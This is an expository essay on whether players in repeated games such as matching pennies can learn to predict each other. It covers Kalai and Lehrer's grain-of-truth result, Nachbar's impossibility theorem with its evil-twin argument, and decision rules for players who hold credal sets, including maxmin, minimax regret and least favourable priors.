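# Whether sets of priors escape the impossibility of learning to predict opponents in repeated games

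## Predicting an opponent who is also learning

A repeated game models people who face the same strategic situation again and again and see what everyone did each time. For example, two petrol stations that set their prices every morning are playing a repeated game. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked whether players who don't initially know each other's plans can learn to predict each other just by watching, and whether their play then settles into an equilibrium. The first major answer was encouraging, but two later ones were not. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, showed that in a large class of games, if players anticipate a rich enough variety of strategies and can forecast every strategy they anticipate, they anticipate none of their opponent's best responses. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found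 games in which perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use.

Both results concern players who each hold one probability distribution over what the other might do. Researchers in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses never fit the world exactly, have proposed giving each player a set of distributions instead, so that she can leave part of her opponent's behaviour unspecified. Few published results bear directly on whether this avoids the impossibility.

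### The game and its vocabulary

In matching pennies two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ. The mismatcher has the opposite payoffs. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is positive when both lean towards the same side and zero as soon as either of them tosses a fair coin.

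In the repeated version, the players keep playing forever. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003), a working paper that preceded the 2005 article, uses the usual set-up, in which two players each have finitely many actions and see both players' actions after every round. A *history* is the list of all actions so far. A *repeated-game strategy*, or simply a strategy, is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next actions after every possible history, including the many that never occur. "Always show heads" is a strategy, and so are "toss a fair coin every round" and "copy whatever the other player showed last".

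Players care less about later rounds than about earlier ones. The *discount factor* δ, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less. A player multiplies the payoff of round n by δ to the power n − 1 and adds up the results. With δ = 0.9, a matcher who wins every round collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and about a third of that comes from rounds after the tenth. With δ = 0, she is myopic and cares only about the current round.

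A player's *belief*, or prior, is one probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. Suppose the matcher is certain that the mismatcher shows heads with some fixed probability q in every round, regardless of history, and considers all values of q equally likely. After n rounds in which he has shown heads k times, Bayes' rule gives her a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for heads next time. Seven heads in ten rounds make it 2/3. Any belief, however elaborate, boils down in this way to a rule that turns histories into forecasts of the next action. Since such a rule has exactly the form of a strategy for the opponent, a player with a belief over many strategies behaves just like a player who is sure of one suitably averaged strategy. (This is a version of Kuhn's theorem, a standard result on games that unfold over time.)

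A *best response* to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff given that belief. The matcher just described believes that her actions cannot influence the mismatcher's later play, so her best response is to show whichever side she currently thinks the mismatcher is more likely to show. Economists call this fictitious play, and *Belief Learning*, a survey article on such models, gives the equivalence with Bayesian updating.

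A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. In the only equilibrium outcome of repeated matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin in every round. If either player favored one side, the other would exploit it, and the first would then want to favor the opposite side.

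A player's *maxmin* payoff is the most she can secure in a round, whatever her opponent does. Her *minmax* payoff is the lowest her opponent can hold her to when she knows his probabilities and responds as well as she can. If neither player could randomise, the matcher could secure only −1, but the mismatcher could not stop her from getting 1 once she knew his choice. When they can randomise, each can toss a fair coin, so her maxmin and minmax payoffs are both 0. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two payoffs are equal in every finite two-player game when players can randomise.

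### Why an opponent is not a coin

A biased coin is easy to learn about because its bias stays the same whatever anyone bets on it, so the record of past tosses becomes a better and better guide. But the mismatcher sees the matcher's moves, and his next move depends on them. Her moves, in turn, depend on her forecasts of him.

A small constructed example shows how badly this can go. Both players use the fictitious play described above, both show heads in the first round, and the matcher settles ties in favour of heads. In round two she forecasts heads with probability 2/3 and shows heads. He has seen her show heads, makes the same forecast about her, and therefore shows tails. In round three her forecast is back to 1/2 and she shows heads again, while his is 3/4 and he shows tails again. In round four she switches to tails and starts to win, until her run of tails grows long enough to make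 him switch too, and they keep switching in this way forever. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in games of this kind the overall frequencies converge to the equilibrium, here half heads and half tails, so the matcher's forecast drifts towards 1/2. But the mismatcher hardly ever randomises, so the true probability of heads is 0 or 1 in nearly every round, and the error in her forecast stays close to one half.

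Foster and Young describe the general mechanism as a feedback loop in which a player acts on her prediction, the opponent observes the action and may change what he does next, and the change spoils the prediction.

An opponent who reacts to past play can still be predictable, because a strategy is a rule for reacting and a player can have beliefs about rules. *Belief Learning* describes an opponent who chooses one action with probability 1 − α, where α is the share of past rounds in which a particular pair of actions was played. His probabilities change with both players' actions, but a player who understands the rule can forecast them as well as anyone could.

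A player *learns to predict* if, along the actual path of play, her forecasts for the next round come arbitrarily close to the opponent's true probabilities, except perhaps on a vanishing share of dates. Some definitions require accuracy at every date from some point on. She must also never have ruled out a history that can occur. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, a forecast of 1/2 is perfect, even though she has no idea which side will come up. She also doesn't have to learn his whole strategy. He may plan to show heads forever if she ever shows tails fifty times in a row. If she never does, she won't find out about this plan, but she may still predict his play accurately.

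### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that players learn to predict each other accurately if each plays a best response to her belief and each belief contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy her opponent actually uses. Their play also approaches equilibrium. As *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) restates the theorem, for any ε > 0, with probability one there is a date after which the probabilities of all future events are within ε of those generated by some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. The grain of truth can be replaced by a somewhat weaker condition, that each player gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually used.

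Kalai and Lehrer's work belongs to a line of research that goes back to Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem on how opinions merge. For next-round forecasts, the shorter textbook argument below is enough to show why a small prior weight has such a large effect.

Let λ be the weight that the matcher's belief puts on the mismatcher's true strategy. Her belief is then a mixture, λ parts truth and 1 − λ parts everything else. It follows that she gives every history at least λ times its true probability, and so the ratio of the true probability to hers can never exceed 1/λ. Now watch that ratio as play goes on. Each round multiplies it by the true probability of the action he took, divided by the probability she had forecast for it. (Her own actions contribute equally to both sides and drop out.) On average the logarithm of this factor is never negative, and whenever her forecast for some action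 is off by η or more, the average is at least 2η². The logarithm of the whole ratio can never rise above ln(1/λ). Bad forecasts use up a fixed budget, and the expected number of rounds in which she misses by η or more is at most

ln(1/λ) / (2η²).

With a prior weight of one in a thousand and misses of at least 0.1, that gives about 345 rounds in the whole infinite game. A weight of one in a million gives about 691, only twice as many.

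The calculation holds even if the mismatcher is learning, reacting to the matcher's play or trying to trick her, as long as he follows a rule to which she gave some probability at the start. Once both players forecast accurately, each player's best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to how the other actually plays, which is roughly what equilibrium means.

The equilibrium is one of the repeated game, which for patient players can look nothing like an equilibrium of a single round. Play may also move from near one approximate equilibrium to near another without settling. The result cannot be extended to exact equilibria. Levy constructed a six-player game in which everyone's belief contains a grain of truth and everyone responds optimally, yet the distribution of play stays as far from that of any exact equilibrium as two probability distributions can be. He left open whether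 such an example exists with two players.

The larger difficulty is the condition itself. A probability distribution can give positive weight to only countably many strategies, and there are uncountably many, so every belief leaves out nearly all of them. Including all the strategies that a sensible opponent would use is also difficult. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the entire class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's has to be outside it, and at least one of them faces an opponent they had ruled out. Fictitious play has this defect, because each player is certain that the other ignores history, though both players use it. Kosoy and Pathak regard the search for a general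 and natural class that contains its own learners as unfinished, despite recent progress.

### A set in place of a prior

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. The philosopher Isaac Levi named these sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them.

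Take a matcher whose view of the next round is "heads with probability between 0.6 and 0.8", and nothing more. If she shows heads, her expected payoff is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the mismatcher shows heads. At q = 0.6 that is 0.2, and at q = 0.8 it is 0.6. The first number is the *lower expectation* of showing heads, the minimum over the set, and the second is the *upper expectation*, the maximum. Showing tails gives −0.6 and −0.2. (Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses Walley's term "lower prevision" for the lower expectation.)

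The credal set puts no weights on its members, so it yields no average. A prior spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 would instead yield a single forecast of 0.7 and a single expected payoff of 0.4. The largest credal set, the *vacuous set*, contains every belief, so under it the expected payoff of either side runs from −1 to 1.

In a repeated game, each member of the set is a belief about the opponent's whole strategy. The idea is appealing because a set can express partial knowledge of that strategy. Suppose the matcher has noticed that the mismatcher never shows the same side three times in a row. She can hold the set of all beliefs that respect this constraint. This set is a *partial model*. Most of the time it leaves the probability of heads anywhere between 0 and 1, but after two heads in a row it makes tails certain, and she can win that round. With a single prior, she would also have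 to assign probabilities to everything else he does, and she would very likely get those wrong.

*Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents* proposes using partial models against the grain-of-truth problem. An agent cannot simulate another agent of equal power without falling into an infinite loop, but it might still observe certain facts about how the other behaves, so it may be able to form a partly correct model even though it cannot form a complete one. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* names Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel as the originators of infra-Bayesianism, which they developed for the wider situation in which the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later essay on repeated games, treats the grain-of-truth problem as the special case of this situation in which the world contains another agent.

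### The question in two halves

The proofs of the impossibility theorems may not apply to players who hold credal sets. Each theorem is stated in terms of a player's forecast and her best response to her belief, but a player with a credal set has many forecasts and perhaps no single belief to respond to. Even if a proof fails for such players, whether they can learn to predict their opponents remains an open question.

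If the impossibility proofs do not apply to players with sets of priors, does what these players achieve count as learning or prediction? Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.7 in every round, and the matcher keeps the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 throughout. Her set always contains the true probability, and she earns an average of 0.4 a round by showing heads, but she has learned nothing, even after a thousand rounds. A matcher with the vacuous set can never be wrong about any opponent. She can also guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, without observing her opponent.

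## Nachbar's theorem for players with one prior

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies if each player has given some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Players could try to meet this condition by each listing the strategies they consider possible for the other and spreading some probability over the whole list. If each player could also find a best response on the other's list, both would play something the other had anticipated, and both would learn to predict each other's play. Nachbar showed that in many games such lists exist only if they leave out strategies that a careful player would want to include.

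### Three conditions on the strategies players consider possible

Let A be the set of strategies that the mismatcher considers possible for the matcher, and let B be the set that the matcher considers possible for the mismatcher. These definitions work for any two players with finitely many actions. Each player has one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

The sets are *learnable* if both players learn to predict whenever the matcher plays a strategy from A and the mismatcher plays one from B. Any countable sets can be learnable, because a player can give some weight to every strategy on a countable list. Some uncountable sets whose members differ only in a few numbers, such as coins with different biases, can also be learnable.

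The sets are *consistent* if, for every ε > 0, A contains a strategy within ε of a best response to the matcher's belief and B contains one within ε of a best response to the mismatcher's. Each strategy must stay within ε of the best after every history the player thinks she could reach, not only at the start. Otherwise she could plan a bad move for round 500, because discounting makes a loss that far ahead negligible in round one.

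The remaining condition, which concerns diversity, has two parts. Nachbar calls it CS in the working paper, for caution and symmetry. First, if a set contains a randomising strategy, it must also contain a *pure* strategy, one that never randomises, that roughly imitates it. After every history, the pure strategy must pick an action to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability ξ. Second, for any pure strategy in A and any translation of the matcher's actions into the mismatcher's, such as "heads becomes tails and tails becomes heads", B must contain a pure strategy that plays the translated action on all but a vanishing share of dates when the two strategies play each other. The same must hold in the other direction.

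The theorem includes the relabelling part because a relabelled strategy is hardly more complicated than the original. If a computer program can compute when to show heads, a few extra lines make it show tails instead. A player who could learn to predict the first program but had ruled out the second might keep making wrong forecasts without noticing the simple pattern behind them. Nachbar (1996) called this thick-headed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, which gave an earlier version of the result.

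Any standard limit on complexity gives sets that are diverse in this sense, as long as the limit is the same for both players. For example, the sets could contain all strategies that remember only the last k rounds, all that a finite automaton can carry out, or all that a computer program can carry out. Even the set with just "always heads" and "always tails" qualifies. But a set that contains only "toss a fair coin every round" doesn't qualify, because it would also have to contain those two strategies.

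The published article splits the condition in two. As Norman (2022) restates it in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, CS now covers only the relabelling, P covers the pure imitations, and together they make CSP. The working paper also requires a translation of every pure strategy, while the published condition requires translations only of the pure strategies in the other player's set. The broader wording is probably a slip. It would disqualify the set with "always heads" and "always tails", which the working paper itself lists as satisfying the condition, because neither strategy can imitate an opponent who alternates. The proof uses only the narrower version.

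### Why the sets can't simply contain everything

The set of all strategies is diverse and contains every best response, but Nachbar shows that no belief makes it learnable. Any belief gives the matcher a rule that turns histories into forecasts. Suppose the mismatcher plays a pure action in every round, choosing heads when this rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less and tails otherwise. This is a valid strategy because it specifies an action after every history, and the matcher's forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

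The argument relies on her having exactly one forecast after each history. If she had only a range of forecasts, the mismatcher would need another rule for choosing the side she doesn't expect.

Statisticians knew about this problem before game theorists. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, considered a forecaster who announces the chance of rain every day. For any such forecaster, he constructed a climate in which, on the days when she announces a certain chance of rain, it rains with a different frequency. Nachbar traces his own theorem to an observation that the statistician A. P. Dawid made in a comment printed right after Oakes's note. A forecasting rule is itself a random process. If the forecaster considers a rich enough class of processes possible, in roughly the sense of the diversity condition, her rule will, loosely speaking, be more complicated than any process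 in that class.

In fictitious play, each player models the other as a coin of unknown bias. The set of all such coins is learnable, since anyone who watches a coin for long enough learns its bias. It is also diverse, because it includes coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails. However, a player who adjusts her forecasts to the history and acts on them doesn't play like a coin, so her strategy is outside the set her opponent considers.

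Suppose she plays like a coin, showing heads with a fixed probability p. After her opponent shows ten heads in a row, the formula given earlier puts the probability of another head at 11/12. Showing heads would then earn her 5/6 in expectation, but playing like a coin earns her only (2p − 1) × 5/6. After ten tails in a row, showing tails would earn her 5/6, but playing like a coin earns her (1 − 2p) × 5/6. The two shortfalls add up to 5/3 whatever p is, so after at least one of these histories she gives up 5/6 or more. No coin is therefore close to a best response, and the sets are inconsistent. Each player is in effect sure of being more sophisticated than the other, which can't be true of both.

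Nachbar also considers a smaller case of matching pennies, in which each player gives some weight to just three strategies for the other: a fair coin every round, always heads, and always tails. These sets are learnable and diverse, but a player who learns from the other's play has to act on it, and none of the three strategies responds to past play. One best response for the matcher is to repeat the mismatcher's first-round choice in every later round, and one for the mismatcher is to show the opposite of the matcher's first-round choice in every later round.

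Suppose both happen to show heads in round one. From then on she shows heads and he shows tails. He sees only heads and comes to expect heads. She sees one head followed by tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails", so she becomes certain that he is tossing a fair coin. She keeps forecasting 1/2 and considers her strategy as good as any other, even though she loses every round after the first.

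### The theorem

Nachbar proved that these examples are typical. His theorem has one version for impatient players and another for players with any degree of patience.

The version for impatient players covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. Each such game has a positive threshold for the discount factor δ. Below that threshold, no sets A and B are learnable, diverse and consistent at once, whatever the players believe.

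The other version compares two payoffs. Write u(a, b) for what a player gets in one round when she plays a and her opponent plays b, and let β stand for any probabilities with which he might mix his actions. Then

M = max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]

m = min over β of [ max over a of u(a, β) ].

M is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single action. It can be lower than the maxmin payoff described earlier, which allows her to randomise. As before, m is her minmax payoff. If M is less than m for both players, no sets satisfy all three conditions at any discount factor below 1. In matching pennies, M is −1 and m is 0. M is also less than m in rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games.

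The theorem covers all beliefs and all sets of strategies because the same belief can often be written in several ways. A matcher who is certain that the mismatcher tosses a fair coin makes the same forecasts as one who thinks the mismatcher fixed an infinite sequence of heads and tails in advance and considers all sequences equally likely. The first seems to consider one strategy possible and the second uncountably many. Nachbar doesn't have to decide which description is right, because he shows that no choice of sets works.

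The published version of the theorem is slightly stronger than the working paper's. According to Constantin and Parashkevov's lecture slides, *Beliefs and Learning in Repeated Games* (2006), it requires learnability only for the pure strategies in the sets.

### Evil twins

Suppose the matcher uses a pure strategy s, which fixes the side she shows after every history. A mismatcher who knows s can use the history to work out which side she will show next, and show the opposite. He doesn't need to see her move first, so his rule is also a pure strategy, and she loses every round against it.

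Nachbar calls an opponent's strategy t an *evil twin* of s if s is not close to a best response to any belief with which a player would learn to predict t while playing s. This requires more than s doing badly against t, because a player can do badly forever without realising it, like the matcher who thinks she is up against a fair coin. But learning to predict an evil twin is enough to make her want to change her strategy.

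In a coordination game, the twin can follow exactly the same rule as the player. In Nachbar's example, both players win 1 if they show different sides of their coins and both lose 1 if they show the same side, so a player and her twin lose every round. The twin hurts himself as much as her, so one might object that she needn't be able to predict him. Norman bases a weaker notion of learnability on this objection.

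It seems reasonable to require that a player who finds a strategy optimal should consider it possible that her opponent uses the same one. Nachbar concludes that in games of this kind no belief meets this requirement, if "consider it possible" means that she could learn to predict the strategy. Every belief has a pure best response, but every pure strategy in these games is its own evil twin, meaning that it isn't a best response if she could learn to predict an opponent who used it.

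The theorem follows if every strategy in A has an evil twin in B. Let s be any strategy in A and t its twin in B. Because the sets are learnable, the matcher's belief would allow her to predict t while playing s. By the definition of a twin, s is then not close to a best response to that belief. This holds for every s in A, so A contains no best response, and the sets are inconsistent. For pure strategies in matching pennies, the twin of s is s with heads and tails swapped, so the relabelling condition ensures that the twin is in B.

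The argument works even if nobody plays the twin. The matcher only needs a belief that would let her learn to predict the twin if her opponent played it, because holding that belief changes how she evaluates her own strategy.

### Why predicting the twin makes her want to switch

In the general construction, the opponent chooses, after every history, the action that minimises her payoff given the action s prescribes for her. Her payoff in each round is then at most M. It remains to show that she comes to expect payoffs this low, and that a player who optimises never expects them.

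Suppose she learns to predict him. He doesn't randomise, so for any η > 0, however small, she gives the action he is about to take a probability above 1 − η on all but a vanishing share of dates. There are then also stretches of any length ℓ during which all her forecasts are this good. At the start of such a stretch, she gives the next ℓ rounds of actual play a probability of at least (1 − η) to the power ℓ. Call the rest λ. If ū is the highest payoff in the game, she expects to earn from then on at most

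[(1 − δ^ℓ) / (1 − δ)] × [(1 − λ)M + λū] + [δ^ℓ / (1 − δ)] × ū.

The last term covers the rounds after the stretch, when she may still expect her best payoff. Discounting makes this term small if the stretch is long, and accurate forecasts make λ small, so the expression can get arbitrarily close to M/(1 − δ). In matching pennies with δ = 0.9, a stretch of 50 rounds and forecasts accurate to within 0.001, she expects at most about −8.9.

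This step multiplies the player's forecasts for successive rounds to get the probability of a sequence of rounds. This works because she has one forecast for each round. If she had a set of priors, each prior would give its own product, and it isn't obvious which should count as her prediction.

A best response must give the player an expected total of at least m/(1 − δ). Whatever her belief, it gives a single forecast for the next round, and at least one action earns m or more on average against that forecast. If she picks such an action in every round, she expects at least m per round. In matching pennies, she could toss a fair coin each round and expect 0 instead of −8.9. So s falls short of a best response by an amount that approaches (m − M)/(1 − δ), which is 10 in this example, and it can't be a best response or close to one.

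Here "best" means the highest expected payoff under a single belief, and Bayes' rule ensures that a player's initially best plan remains best after every history she thought possible. A player with a credal set needs a different definition of "best" and a different updating rule, so this step has to be checked again for her.

The version for impatient players uses a different twin, who picks the action that makes her regret her own action most. If she has no weakly dominant action, every action she could take is a mistake against some action of his. Let w be the largest regret he can guarantee whatever she does, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. She predicts the regret, and future payoffs cannot make up for it if w > Dδ/(1 − δ). In matching pennies, w and D are both 2, so the argument works for any δ below 1/2.

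A small constructed game shows why it can fail for patient players. A player chooses top or bottom, and her opponent chooses left or right. Top gives her 1 against left and 3 against right, while bottom gives her 0 and 4. Neither action is weakly dominant, but M and m are both 1. Suppose she always plays top and he always plays right. She predicts this perfectly and knows that bottom would give her 4 this round instead of 3. But she may believe that if she ever played bottom, he would switch to left forever, leaving her at most 1 a round. Staying with top is worth 3/(1 − δ), and trying bottom is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so she does best to stay if δ is at least 1/3. She never tests her belief about his reaction, so accurate forecasts along the path of play don't correct it.

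When M is below m, the twin pushes her payoff lower than fear of punishment could justify, because he can't threaten her with less than m. Nachbar left open whether the theorem needs this gap when players are patient. He knew of no game without weakly dominant actions in which all three conditions hold.

### From pure to randomised strategies

So far the matcher has used a pure strategy, which her twin can copy and invert. If she tosses a fair coin every round instead, no opponent can hold her below 0 on average. Nachbar points out that the theorem still applies, because avoiding bad results is not the same as optimising. A fair coin is a best response only if she believes heads and tails are equally good, and then "always heads" is also a best response. But the evil twin of "always heads" is "always tails". If she could learn to predict that strategy, "always heads" wouldn't be a best response,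 and neither would the coin.

The lemma that makes this precise also allows for small errors. Suppose a randomised strategy σ is within ε of the best after every history she thinks she can reach. Let s be a pure strategy that always picks an action to which σ gives a probability above ξ. Write V for her expected payoff from σ after some history, V* for the best payoff available there, and J(a) for what she expects if she plays a now and goes back to σ afterwards. V is an average of the values J(a), weighted by the probabilities in σ. If s picks the action a*, then

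V* − ε ≤ V ≤ ξJ(a*) + (1 − ξ)V*,

and therefore J(a*) ≥ V* − ε/ξ. An action that makes up a substantial share of a nearly optimal mixture can't be very bad itself. If she follows s in every round, the losses add up to at most ε/ξ × (1 + δ + δ² + …), so s is within

ε / [(1 − δ)ξ]

of the best.

If A contains σ, the diversity condition guarantees that it also contains such an s. When A is learnable, s falls too far short of the best because of its twin, so σ must fall short as well. In matching pennies with δ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.4, s falls short by at least 10, so σ falls short by at least 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

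This settled a case that Nachbar's earlier work had left largely open, in which players randomise and also optimise only approximately. If the impossibility had not held in that case, one could have answered his result by assuming that real players are slightly less than rational.

The lemma depends on V being an average of the values J(a). A player who maximises her expected payoff under one belief can never gain by mixing two actions, because the mixture's value lies between theirs. With a credal set and the maxmin rule, this can fail. If the matcher has no idea what the mismatcher will show, heads and tails each have a lower expectation of −1, but a fair coin has a lower expectation of 0. Since the mixture is better than either action, one can't conclude from its value that the actions are nearly as good. Nachbar noted that a strict preference for randomising would require a decision theory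 other than Savage's, the standard account on which a rational person acts as if she had a single probability distribution, but he did not pursue this.

### Games and beliefs that escape

The version for impatient players doesn't apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Defecting then earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so always defecting is a best response to any belief for an impatient player. Consistency holds as long as each player considers "always defect" possible for the other. The version for all discount factors doesn't apply either, since M and m are both 0.

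Players who start in a Nash equilibrium also satisfy two of the conditions. If the matcher and the mismatcher are each certain that the other tosses a fair coin, their forecasts are right from the first round and tossing a coin is a best response. But their beliefs fail the diversity condition, which would require them to consider "always heads" and "always tails" possible too. Once they give these strategies enough weight to be able to learn them, tossing a coin stops being a best response. Nachbar concludes that if players are to learn and also to optimise within the sets, their beliefs must contain something like an equilibrium before the game begins. The beliefs can include strategies other than the opponent's actual one, but they must exclude some simple variants of the strategies they include.

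How serious this objection is depends on how reasonable the diversity condition is. The condition ignores payoffs, so a player has to take a strategy seriously even if no sensible opponent would use it. Nachbar accepts that a better theory of where beliefs come from would take payoffs into account, and that a prudent player might then violate his condition. But violating it isn't enough to escape the impossibility result. If one player's set contains the pure strategies that finite automata can carry out and the other's contains those that Turing machines can carry out, the sets are not diverse in his sense, but they are still inconsistent whenever they are learnable.

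Players can also learn to predict each other without satisfying consistency. According to *Belief Learning*, a variant of fictitious play in which players optimise only approximately converges to an approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies. In matching pennies, the players still believe that they face a coin of fixed bias, and the set of such coins still contains no best response. The theorem rules out beliefs with a certain combination of properties, so it doesn't imply that any particular pair of players will fail to predict each other.

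Finally, the theorem covers only players whose forecasts are a fixed function of history. In some models of learning, players choose their forecasting rule partly at random. For example, they might use one rule for a long time but occasionally replace it with another drawn at random, which amounts to abandoning their prior. No single belief about the opponent's strategy is equivalent to this procedure, so these players aren't Bayesian in the usual sense, and Nachbar notes that his theorem has no implications for them.

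## How a player with a set of priors chooses

Under a credal set, each strategy has a range of expected payoffs, and these ranges often overlap, so a player needs a rule other than maximizing expected payoff. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six of the proposed rules. Three well-known rules lead to different choices even in a single round of matching pennies.

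### Maxmin, minimax regret and E-admissibility

Under the *maxmin rule*, a player chooses the strategy whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989, and statisticians call it Γ-maximin. Suppose the matcher thinks that the mismatcher shows heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Her lowest expected payoff from showing heads is then 0.2, and any mixture with tails would reduce it, so she shows heads.

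Suppose the interval now runs from 0.4 to 0.7. If she leans towards heads, she expects a loss at q = 0.4, and if she leans towards tails, she expects a loss at q = 0.7. Only a fair coin guarantees 0, so it is her unique choice, as it is whenever 0.5 lies strictly inside the interval. A player with the single forecast 0.5 would be indifferent between heads, tails and the coin. The maxmin player strictly prefers the coin because *hedging* in this way protects her against several beliefs at once.

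The *regret* of a strategy under some member is the gap between its expected payoff and the highest expected payoff available under that member. A player who follows *minimax regret*, a rule that comes from Savage, chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. If the interval is 0.6 to 0.8, heads is best under every member, so the matcher shows heads and has no regret. If it is 0.4 to 0.7 and she shows heads with probability p, her regret is 0.4p at the lower end and 0.8(1 − p) at the upper end. The larger of these regrets is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3. She leans towards heads because she could gain more from heads than from tails, and she accepts a possible expected loss of about 0.07 that a maxmin player would avoid.

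Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any choice that is optimal under at least one prior in the set. It permits only heads for the first interval. It permits every choice for the second, because heads is optimal when q is above 0.5, tails when q is below 0.5, and every mixture of the two when q is exactly 0.5.

### The least favourable prior

All three rules nevertheless lead to a strategy that is a best response to some member of the set. For E-admissibility this is true by definition. For maxmin, that member is called the *least favourable prior*. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, prove that it exists for problems with a single observation and finitely many outcomes and actions. A repeated game has infinitely many histories, so proving that it exists there takes a longer argument. The one below is derived from standard tools and is not a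 published theorem about repeated games.

Write U(σ, μ) for the discounted payoff the matcher expects from a strategy σ under a belief μ, and let C be her credal set. Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's, gives

max over σ of [ min over μ in C of U(σ, μ) ] = min over μ in C of [ max over σ of U(σ, μ) ]

if U is linear and continuous in each argument and both σ and μ range over sets that are convex and compact. (In a compact set, every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set.)

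- U is linear because the expected payoff of a mixture is the average of the expected payoffs. The strategies here are probability distributions over pure strategies, which Kuhn's theorem turns back into rules for randomising after each history.

- Discounting makes U continuous. If two pairs of pure strategies agree on the first N rounds, their payoffs differ by at most Dδ^N/(1 − δ), where D is again the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in one round. In matching pennies with δ = 0.9 and N = 100, that is about 0.0005.

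- A pure strategy picks one of finitely many actions after each of countably many histories. The set of all such strategies is compact, and so is the set of probability distributions over it. C is a closed part of a compact set, which makes it compact too.

Let V be the common value of the two sides, σ* any maxmin-optimal strategy, and μ* a member that attains the minimum on the right. Since σ* secures at least V against every member,

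V ≤ U(σ*, μ*) ≤ max over σ of U(σ, μ*) = V.

The inequalities must be equalities, so σ* is a best response to μ*.

For the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, the least favourable prior is 0.6, and heads is the best response to it. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, it is 0.5, and the fair coin is a best response. But heads and tails are also best responses to 0.5, and neither is maxmin-optimal. In both cases her choice is reasonable for someone whose single belief is the least favourable prior, but in the second case that belief doesn't explain why she rejects heads and tails.

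The argument needs a closed set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues showed that comparing options in pairs can fail to pick out the best responses when the set is not closed. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the matcher thinks that q is strictly above 0.5 and at most 0.8. Heads and a fair coin are both maxmin-optimal, because q can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 and so neither guarantees more than 0. But heads is strictly better than the coin for every q in the set, so the coin is not a best response to any of them.

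If a convex set of priors contains a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, it must also contain their equal mixture. In a repeated game, the mixture's forecast changes with the observed flips. It starts at 0.7, and Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.79 after ten heads in a row. The least favourable prior in a convex set can therefore be one whose forecasts change as play continues.

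The least favourable prior depends on the stakes, so it should not be treated as the player's opinion about her opponent. Take the interval from 0.2 to 0.7, and suppose that the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both players show heads. Heads now earns her 4q − 1 and tails 1 − 2q. The better of the two is worth least at q = 1/3, so the least favourable prior moves from 1/2 to 1/3, although her information about the mismatcher has not changed. Grünwald and Halpern defend the maxmin rule against the charge of excessive pessimism by pointing out that the worst-case choice often matches what a Bayesian would do with a "maximum entropy" prior, roughly the most evenly spread one available. Few people consider that prior pessimistic.

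The result also does not guarantee sensible play after every history. The least favourable prior may give probability zero to histories that have positive probability under other priors in the set. After such a history, a strategy can prescribe a foolish action and still be a best response to the least favourable prior.

### The same result for minimax regret

Under the regret criterion, the adversary can't pick just one member of the set. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.7, the matcher's regret is zero at q = 0.5 and largest at the two ends. She should show tails at q = 0.4 and heads at q = 0.7, so p = 2/3 is not optimal at either end.

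The solution is to let the adversary draw a member at random. Let π be a probability distribution over C. The matcher's average regret is then

average over π of [ max over τ of U(τ, μ) ] − average over π of U(σ, μ).

Average regret is linear in σ and in π, and the minimax theorem applies as before. Let σ* be a minimax-regret strategy and π* the adversary's optimal distribution. Then σ* minimises average regret under π*. The first term doesn't depend on σ, so σ* maximises the second, which by linearity equals U(σ, μ̄), where μ̄ is the average of the members of C weighted by π*. So σ* is a best response to μ̄, which belongs to C because C is closed and convex.

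In the example, the adversary picks q = 0.4 two thirds of the time and q = 0.7 otherwise. The average q is 0.5, and p = 2/3 is one of many best responses to it.

### Kosoy's Bayes-Savage agents

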